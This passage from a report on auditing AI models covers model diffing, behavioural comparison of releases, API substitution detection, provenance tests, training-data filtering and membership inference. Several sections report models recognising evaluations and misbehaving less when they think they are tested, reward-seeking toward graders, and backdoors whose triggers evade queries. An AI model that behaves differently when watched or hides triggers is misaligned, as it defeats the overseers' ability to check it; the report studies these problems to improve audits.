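| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Narrower pro-China topics, such as Taiwan (Qwen) | Some missing | 2 of 3 each | 2 or 3 of 5 each |

An auditor who trained the crosscoder only once could therefore miss a real difference. Most of the features it assigned to one model also reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an introduction to the work for a general audience, describes the method as a screening tool that can produce thousands of candidates, few of which may matter. The method also needs white-box access to both models, and the largest model tested had about 21 billion parameters.

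#### Why a difference between families doesn't reveal its origin

An exclusive feature means that one model has a distinct direction for a concept and the other has no close equivalent. Llama may still be able to recognise Communist Party rhetoric well. The feature also doesn't show how Qwen acquired it. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, architecture and post-training, any of which could be responsible. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from Chinese web pages. Anthropic and the researchers both stress that the method can't distinguish between these possibilities.

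The DeepSeek model has a similar feature, but that doesn't show where the feature came from, because the two Chinese models share a base. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model. The feature could come from that base, or each company's post-training could have produced its own version.

In this case, Alibaba has published the base model, so an auditor could check whether the feature was already there before either company's post-training. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder may not be the right tool for this, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments that it can struggle to isolate the differences between a base model and its own fine-tune. It would be more direct to measure the known Qwen direction in the base model's activations, then strengthen it and see whether the model begins to write the same propaganda.

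## What can comparing outputs reveal?

Most of the comparisons so far need weights or activations, which outsiders rarely get for a closed model. But outsiders can usually query the model's current release and, until the developer retires it, the previous one. Behavioural diffing looks for differences between two such versions using only their outputs, and developers can apply it in the same way to snapshots from a training run. Researchers hope that it will also find changes that ordinary tests miss because nobody thought to test for them.

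### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use a fixed set of prompts:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts to both models and save one answer from each. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between the two answers to each prompt, such as "Model A is more verbose".
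3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder and group similar descriptions into clusters.
4. Have the language model summarise each cluster as one hypothesis. The hypothesis names the model that most of the descriptions pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, discard the cluster.
5. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge, also a language model, sees both answers in random order and picks the one that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis names.

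Call a verdict "right" if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names and "wrong" if it picks the other. Kempf and colleagues then define two measures:

frequency = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Earlier work used a single score, right minus wrong as a share of all prompts, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour scores 0.1 if it appears on 10% of prompts and always in the named model, but also if it appears on every prompt and in the named model only 55% of the time. An auditor would want to follow up the first behaviour, but the second is little better than chance at identifying the model.

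The researchers tried the method on a small Qwen chat model that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). It was accurate on all 17, but with so few cases the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

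They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. The preview used more tables and equations, an undocumented change that the researchers confirmed by counting. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge's frequency for the table hypothesis was 11.4%, close to the count. The extra tables are harmless, but they are a useful check on the judge because they are easy to count.

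The method failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It detected two real side effects of the fine-tuning, shorter answers and more invented facts, but missed the assumption. Few WildChat prompts could reveal the assumption, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. A second method, which analyses the answers with a sparse autoencoder in a separate model, also missed the assumption.

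Accuracy and frequency describe only the hypotheses a method produced, so they don't indicate how many real differences it missed. Kempf and colleagues therefore don't consider such methods ready to serve as audits on their own. The hypotheses also need to be tested on fresh data, because a pattern found in one set of answers may be a coincidence. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) generates hypotheses from one set of prompts and tests them statistically on another. All answers to a given prompt stay in the same set, so the second set is new.

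### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts reveals only the differences those prompts bring out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) instead built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts and question two models at once. Each agent starts from a short seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and has ten turns. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model but can't see the models' reasoning. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that would refute any hypothesis it forms about a difference, and to report no difference if that hypothesis fails.

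The team ran the agent from 50 seeds on each of several pairs of Gemini models. Two of the findings concerned safety:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the prompt mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all the policy-violating requests that the agent tried, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite complied with some of them.

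The team spot-checked such findings but did not measure how often each behaviour occurs. As a stricter test, it gave the agent two identical models, so any reported difference had to be false. It describes the rate of false findings as low. The exact rate matters, because a 5% error rate would still produce two or three false findings on average across 50 runs. The team expects that using a separate agent to check each hypothesis would substantially reduce the errors.

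It then gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, for example never to use the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks. The agent often identified both the behaviour and its trigger, but was better at finding the behaviour. It did worst when none of its prompts set off the trigger. In one run, the altered model used British spelling only if the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but none of the 50 seeds contained one. The agent missed this behaviour and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

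#### What does the second model add?

Many of these behaviours were so odd that an agent with only the altered model could spot them, so the team tried subtler ones, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. An agent that could query both models almost always did better than a nearly identical agent that could query only the altered one. Two-space indentation, for example, looks normal until it is compared with the original model's code. In one case, the agent with both models found the new indentation, though not its trigger, while the other agent reported that the model named almost all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby".

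This is more direct evidence of the value of a second model than the auditing games provide. Minder and colleagues' black-box agent always had a reference model and the *AuditBench* agent never did, so neither experiment isolated the effect of having one. However, Google DeepMind's two models differed only in the planted behaviour. Two successive releases differ in many ways, and the agent would have to pick out the important difference.

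The team's test on the Gemma model with the hidden gender assumption suggests how hard that is. The agents reported several differences that held up to spot checks, such as shorter answers and less formatting, but they again missed the assumption. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, whose fine-tuning had made it generally worse and so produced more conspicuous differences. That is a fair criticism of the organism as a benchmark, but a real update can also have conspicuous side effects that hide a more important change. An auditor who already suspected the assumption could test for it by asking the model what to wear to a wedding.

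If both interfaces return token probabilities, the auditor can also amplify the difference between the two sets of probabilities, as *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does.

### How many answers does a comparison need?

A behaviour that occurs with probability 0.001 on each prompt still has a 5% chance of never appearing in about 3,000 samples. In the 1,000 prompts that Kempf and colleagues used to generate hypotheses, it would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a single appearance would not form a cluster.

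Measuring a change in a known behaviour takes more samples than seeing it once. Suppose that the behaviour occurs at rate *p*₁ in one version and *p*₂ in the other. The number of samples needed from each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 samples from each model.

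| Rate in one version | Rate in the other | Samples needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Each row is a doubling, but the auditor needs more samples to detect a doubling when the behaviour is rarer. The figures are also for an auditor testing one hypothesis. If a diffing method proposes 40 hypotheses and none is true, an average of two will pass a 5% test by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor can divide the threshold by 40, but then distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 4,900 samples from each model.

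Many answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt, so an audit also needs a variety of prompts. A few thousand runs of an agent that works for hours cost far more than a few thousand short answers. The rates of such agents' most worrying behaviours may therefore be the hardest to compare.

### Has the model behind the interface changed?

An audit of one version is of little use if the provider later serves another under the same name. Providers may fine-tune a model, replace it with a cheaper one, or quantise it, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from a reference model and *Q* the distribution from the interface. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence is strong enough to reject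 it, is

P = Q

An auditor can get the reference answers from published weights or from the same interface at an earlier date. Saving answers from every release gives the auditor a partial substitute for any checkpoint the developer later retires, limited to the prompts the auditor chose at the time.

Gao and colleagues compare answers to the same prompt position by position and count how often they match. If the models are the same, answers from *P* and *Q* should match each other as often as two answers from the same source do. The distance between the models is

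matches within P + matches within Q − 2 × matches between P and Q

Suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no", and *P* answers "yes" 90% of the time and *Q* 60%. Two answers from *P* match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from *Q* with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the distance is at least as large as the original.

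With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It could also detect fine-tuning on subjects unrelated to the prompts. When Llama 3 8B had been fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 coding examples, the test detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia passages.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven returned answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model's would. An undisclosed change of settings could also produce such a difference, so the results don't show that the providers were cheating.

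#### Allowing for small changes

For a regulator that has approved a model, *P* = *Q* may be too strict, since almost any update would violate it. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour and allow it to change a little. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is

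distance between the old and new scores ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier answers which scores distinguish the two versions. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

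For example, suppose φ is 0.1 for every old score and −0.1 for every new one. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per prompt and passes 20 after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, the factor is about 1.14 and the auditor needs 23 prompts. Real scores overlap much more, and in the experiments the test usually needed hundreds of prompts.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small chat models by fine-tuning, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. They then fine-tuned the original on ordinary tasks and set the test's tolerance to the distance that changing only the sampling settings produces. The test still flagged every fine-tuned version for increased toxicity. The most toxic version had been trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes,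 and it was more toxic than a version that others had deliberately trained to refuse less.

This test answers a regulator's question more directly than a general test of equality does, but someone has to choose the behaviour and find a way to score it. Richter and colleagues note that this is still an open problem for deception and sandbagging.

#### Honest variation and partial substitution

A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that this can defeat model equality testing. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. A provider could also recognise likely audit prompts and use the advertised model only for those.

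Detection is harder because honest providers choose different temperatures, which control how random the answers are. They may also penalise repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether any legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced the answers. With thresholds that allowed for all these configurations, model equality testing had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

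*API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that stand out, because a substitute model produces these, whereas a provider's settings shift all the answers together. The auditor runs the advertised model on the returned text and measures how surprising each answer is compared with what the model would typically write. The auditor then picks the temperature at which the answers are, on average, as surprising as expected, and counts those that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

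With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest interfaces. It did worst at distinguishing successive releases of a model. At default settings, it never detected substitution when the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, supplied 10% of the answers, and it did so only 7% of the time when that release supplied 25%. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

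People who use a model through a reseller cannot directly verify which model answers them. For these cases, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint.

#### Cheap monitoring

Monitoring is much cheaper when an API returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare the averages from two periods. In small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA updates were much harder to detect because they change the weights less. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality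 testing.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected models with public weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate. It also requires providers to return log-probabilities, and only 23% of the interfaces that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model interfaces, did so.

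Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely answer. Suppose an update raises one token's logit by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers (counting only these two tokens) rises from 50% to about 52%. At a temperature of 0.05, the model divides logits by 0.05 before converting them into probabilities, so the gap becomes 2 and the token's share rises to 88%. Most of the interfaces tested had such prompts. The method performed as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

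### Which model does it descend from?

An auditor who knows which public model a deployed model descends from may be able to use the public model as a reference. Comparing outputs can provide evidence of descent if the auditor has a candidate ancestor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tests whether two models' answers are more similar than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead returns a set of candidates that is guaranteed, with a chosen probability such as 95%, to include every true ancestor among the candidates tested.

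These methods let the auditor choose the prompts. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, presented at ICML in 2026, asked what is possible when the auditor can't. They found that one log-probability per returned token makes a large difference. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum over its tokens:

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

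One value per token is enough to calculate how likely the deployed model was to write the text. Kim and Lee used such likelihoods to distinguish descendants of a known model from other models in the same family. Across 182 variants in six families, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00.

The same signal could not show which descendant the provider was serving or reconstruct a family tree, and it failed under a system prompt designed to mislead the auditor. It disappeared without log-probabilities, although comparing the text itself still worked when the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee recommend one log-probability per token as a transparency standard that would place little burden on providers, but they treat the resulting evidence as grounds for further investigation, not as proof.

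An auditor can learn more by choosing the text that the model scores. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the auditor can submit any prompt and answer and receive the log-probability of each token in the answer. The auditor can then infer which model was fine-tuned from which, if they know the possible fine-tuning tasks and have sample text for each.

If the interface returns only text, the auditor can estimate a token's probability by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt and counting how often the token appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) did this with up to 16 samples per prompt. The estimates ranked tokens in nearly the same order as the true probabilities, which is all the paper's test requires. Sixteen samples are far too few for finding rare behaviour, since a token with a probability of 0.001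 would usually not appear in them.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness can make a comparison between two versions misleading even with a large sample. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *m* when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share *a* of tests. The auditor then observes a rate of

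(1 − a) × m

Suppose both versions of a model misbehave at the same rate, *m* = 4%, in ordinary use, but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises half the tests and the new version recognises three quarters, the auditor will see misbehaviour rates of 2% and 1%. With 2,300 samples from each version, the auditor would probably conclude that misbehaviour had halved. Taking more samples would make the auditor more confident in this wrong conclusion.

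Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tests models for deception and sabotage, met this problem in February 2026. According to *A Science of Scheming*, where Apollo lists its evaluations, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

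Anthropic could investigate further because it had the activations. When it suppressed an internal direction that separates tests from ordinary conversations, the model misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. The model with suppression also misbehaved more often than the previous version, Opus 4.5, did without it, but this comparison is unfair because Opus 4.5 might also have behaved worse with its test recognition suppressed.

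An auditor with black-box access can instead vary the clues in a prompt. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR planted fake labels in some of its tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous hacking ability, and rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Such an experiment measures the effect of one clue, but a model may recognise a test from other clues that the auditor hasn't noticed.

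In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen. In July, Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, which included pre-release checkpoints. Such a comparison is reassuring only if the models recognise tests about equally often and respond similarly when they do.

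Apollo raised a related concern in a paper that month. Visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, but they may only be getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Apollo found that the reinforcement learning used in production increases this reward-seeking. Such a model would be hard to distinguish by its outputs alone from one whose aims had improved, because both would behave well whenever they expected to be graded.

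### Hidden triggers

A backdoored model may pass a test without recognising it, because it behaves normally until a prompt contains its trigger. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find backdoors. *Trust from afar* tested altered versions of GPT-2, a small model, and found that detection depended more on the choice of queries than on the type of alteration. One backdoored version passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single suitable query exposed it.

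Finding that query by chance is practically impossible if the trigger is long enough. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which can form about 3.5 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. At a million queries per second, trying them all would take about a trillion years. Clever searches can do much better against carelessly designed triggers, but cryptographic results show that no general method can guarantee from queries alone that a model has no hidden trigger. Querying an earlier checkpoint as well doesn't remove this limit, because the two versions may give identical answers to every prompt that lacks the trigger.

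## Which claims about training can be checked without intermediate checkpoints?

A developer can make claims about training that querying the model won't settle. It may claim that it removed dangerous material from the data, that it never used certain documents, that an odd behavior appeared late in training and by accident, or that the training run it described produced the released weights. The final model contains some evidence about each of these claims, but it is usually more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming it.

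### Did the developer remove dangerous material?

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with GPT-4o's filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in biology and hacking even after adversarial fine-tuning. Anyone with enough computing power can try a similar test, because the weights are public. But the test measures only the model's abilities, and OpenAI has not released a version trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters kept the model below the threshold.

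The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a similar claim in October 2026 and gave figures for the effect. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training scaled up, and traced the rise to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in the RL mix. It removed both for the open release but kept general coding tasks.

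Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Version | Tasks solved | Can outsiders test it? |
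|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes, the weights are public |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% | No |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes, the weights are public |

Outsiders can run their own exploit tests on the two public models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had already done this for K3, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. But comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro would be misleading about the effect of the data cuts. The score on Moonshot's test rose by 47.7 points between the two models, so an outsider might suspect that Moonshot had removed nothing. The effect is visible only in a comparison with the unreleased version, which gained 57.2 points. On these figures, the cuts prevented about a sixth of the gain.

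Even that estimate may be unreliable. Moonshot also measured 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, and all four scores fit a test with 21 tasks (7, 17, 18 and 19 solved) or a multiple of 21. If the test had only 21 tasks, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. An auditor with access to the comparison version could settle this by running both versions on several hundred new tasks.

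#### What controlled experiments show

To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers need two models that differ only in the filtered data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version discards all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version uses a classifier to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and keeps those it labels harmless.

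The filtered models did poorly on questions related to biological weapons, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

This difference suggests a partial check on a developer's claim. The auditor fine-tunes the final model on the subject the developer says it filtered out and measures how quickly the model learns it. If the model learns it within a few dozen steps, it almost certainly still had the knowledge, so the filter failed or the developer never applied it. If the model learns it slowly, the knowledge was probably missing. The auditor should run this test without search tools, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous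 information when it appears in the prompt.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the developer removed the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interleaved ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. Because this method requires training on the unwanted material, a model can look thoroughly filtered even though its developer used the data it claims to have avoided. This hardly matters for a safety assessment, but it does matter for a claim about what the training data contained.

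An ability can also survive even when the developer filters the training data honestly. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) still used a linear probe on Evo 2's activations to predict virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as with a model trained without such filtering. The probe shows that the ability survived, but not how much the filter reduced it, because nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out. To allow such a comparison, that study trains protein models of several sizes at different levels of filtering.

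A filtering claim also covers only the stage of training it names. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. A true claim about pretraining data may therefore describe the final model poorly. The same result suggests that a developer could help an auditor by training a copy of the filtered model on the removed data, which would be cheaper than pretraining a second model from scratch. The copy would only approximate a model trained on that data from the start, but it would be more informative than having no comparison.

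To confirm that the filter ran, the auditor needs outside-the-box access to the filter's code, its log of removed documents, and samples of what remained. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the developer trained this model on the filtered data.

### Did the developer use this data?

Authors, patients and publishers often want to know whether a developer trained a model on their documents. Membership inference is an attempt to find out from the model's predictions. Training on a document raises the probability the model assigns to it, so an unusually high probability is a sign that the document was in the training data.

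The difficulty is that some text is easy to predict anyway. Suppose that the final model gives a standard legal notice an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and a patient's medical record −2.2. The notice looks more like training data. But if the starting model gave the notice −1.0 as well and the record −3.0, fine-tuning changed nothing for the notice and raised the record by 0.8. The auditor can therefore use the difference as the score:

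score = log p(document, final model) − log p(document, starting model)

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) gives an unusually direct measurement of what the starting model adds. Jun and No fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They trained on 1,000 documents from each of six sources in turn, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and tried to tell those documents from 1,000 others from the same source.

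Jun and No's method masks the 64 tokens that seem hardest for the starting model to predict, then measures how much better the fine-tuned model restores them. It caps each token's influence so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. They also designed a version for auditors who have only the final model. This version measures how much more likely the model rates the real token than the other tokens to which it assigns high probability.

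| Model and measure | With the starting model | With the final model alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.609 |
| LLaDA, training documents found at 10% false alarms | 75% | 20% |
| Dream, AUROC | 0.942 | 0.638 |
| Dream, training documents found at 10% false alarms | 83% | 20% |

Both versions used the same fine-tuned models and documents. Random guessing would find 10% of the training documents at this false alarm rate, so the final model alone gave only a weak signal. In another control, Jun and No used the starting model only to choose which tokens to mask, without subtracting its predictions, and the AUROC was 0.562 for LLaDA and 0.618 for Dream. Nearly all the benefit of the starting model therefore came from subtracting its predictions.

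The starting models here were pretrained bases, so this is some of the best evidence for the value of a base checkpoint. But each fine-tune was a single narrow round of training applied directly to the base, unlike a commercial model's post-training. The signal also weakens when the model is trained on each document fewer times. With two passes through the fine-tuning data, the AUROC with the starting model was 0.73.

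#### Pretraining data and fine-tuning data

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine several signs that a document was in the training data of an ordinary left-to-right model. Their method uses a small set of documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in that data. For fine-tuning data, the signs include a comparison with the starting model. This comparison is unavailable for pretraining data because pretraining begins from random weights.

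| Documents | Training stage | Passes through the data | Starting model used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | About one | No | 0.755 |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning | Ten | Yes | 0.848 |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning | Two | Yes | 0.970 |

The starting model may not explain the whole difference between the first row and the others, because the models, the documents and the number of passes differ too. Niu and colleagues suggest that greater exposure during fine-tuning may explain the stronger signal. Their other results show that comparing against the starting model isn't always the best method. On the medical records, simple comparisons with it reached at most 0.781, while a method that measures how the model's predictions change when the auditor adds a masked copy of the document to the prompt reached 0.935. On the synthetic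 text, the best simple comparison reached 0.807 and the masked-copy method reached 0.610.

For pretraining data, the closest equivalent to a starting model would be an intermediate checkpoint from just before training reached a given document. An auditor would need a record of the order of the training data to find that checkpoint.

#### Why "we did not use it" is harder to check

Niu and colleagues start from the assumption that a document was not in the training data, and reject this only if its score is high compared with documents known to be absent. With *n* such documents, the p-value is

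p = (1 + number of absent documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If a suspect document scores higher than all of 99 documents that weren't in the training data, p is 0.01. A high p-value doesn't show that the developer left the document out, because most training documents don't score unusually high either. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method found 15.6% of the scientific papers in the pretraining data.

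False alarms also add up when few of the suspect documents were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 papers and the developer trained on 100 of them. At the same threshold, the auditor would correctly flag about 16 papers and wrongly flag about 99. Niu and colleagues therefore also use a procedure that limits the expected share of wrongly flagged papers in the final list. With a limit of 10%, it flagged at most about 13% of the papers that the model had been trained on.

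An auditor can get a much clearer answer about a whole collection of papers than about a single paper. One test compared a collection's scores with those of papers absent from the training data. When half the collection had been in the training data, the test detected a difference about 75% of the time for collections of 30 papers and every time for collections of 100. A publisher could therefore learn that a developer probably used its journals, but not which articles.

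All of these checks need documents that the model did not train on but that resemble the suspect ones. If a publisher compares old articles with ones written after the model's release, the two groups may score differently just because language and topics have changed. In one experiment on the medical records, Niu and colleagues filled the comparison group mostly with long answers, and the share of false accusations rose above the limit when only a tenth of the suspect records were real training data. Their method also needs some documents that the model is known to have trained on, which they suggest developers could supply.

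Membership inference is a poor way to check whether Moonshot removed hacking texts from its training data. The auditor would have to guess which texts had been in the data, and even if none scored high, Moonshot might still have trained on some of them. The developer's data records are much stronger evidence for checking this kind of denial, if the auditor can verify that they are complete.

### When and why did a behaviour arise?

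Testing a final model can reveal that a habit exists, but not when it developed. Developers regularly look at earlier snapshots to find that out. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate to follow how dangerous abilities changed during training. Moonshot used the same kind of tracking, found that hacking ability grew with post-training, and changed the data in response.

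Snapshots have also revealed growing evaluation awareness. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared internal features in an early and a late post-training snapshot while the model read prompts from misalignment tests. Some of the features that had strengthened most were related to recognising fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing features of this kind made the final model misbehave more often in some tests, and later had the same effect on Opus 4.6.

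This history can help a developer tell whether a model that rarely misbehaves in tests has better aims or has merely learned to recognise tests. The improvement is more likely to be real if misbehaviour fell while evaluation awareness stayed constant. If awareness rose just as misbehaviour fell, the developer has reason to investigate further. Outsiders usually see only the developer's summary, and the developer decides which snapshots and measurements to publish.

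Anyone can do this work on models with published checkpoints, as Heidari and colleagues did with Olmo 3. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, along with the order of their training data, so researchers can look up what a model was trained on between any two checkpoints.

To show that particular text caused a change, researchers still have to change the data and retrain, as in the OLMo 2 study. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others can study how removing one part of the data affects a model's behaviour and inner workings. The main weakness of such evidence is that it may not apply to commercial models, because most fully open models are much smaller and their post-training includes far less of the large-scale RL that developers suspect of causing some of the most worrying behaviours.

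### Did the declared training run produce this model?

So far, the auditor has had to trust that the data, logs and snapshots belong to the model under audit. A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset and deploy a model trained on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call a procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a set of weights a proof-of-training-data. In outline, their procedure works as follows:

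1. The developer commits to a random seed, a number that fixes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. This stops the developer from starting with secretly trained weights or choosing a convenient order afterwards.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments.
3. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
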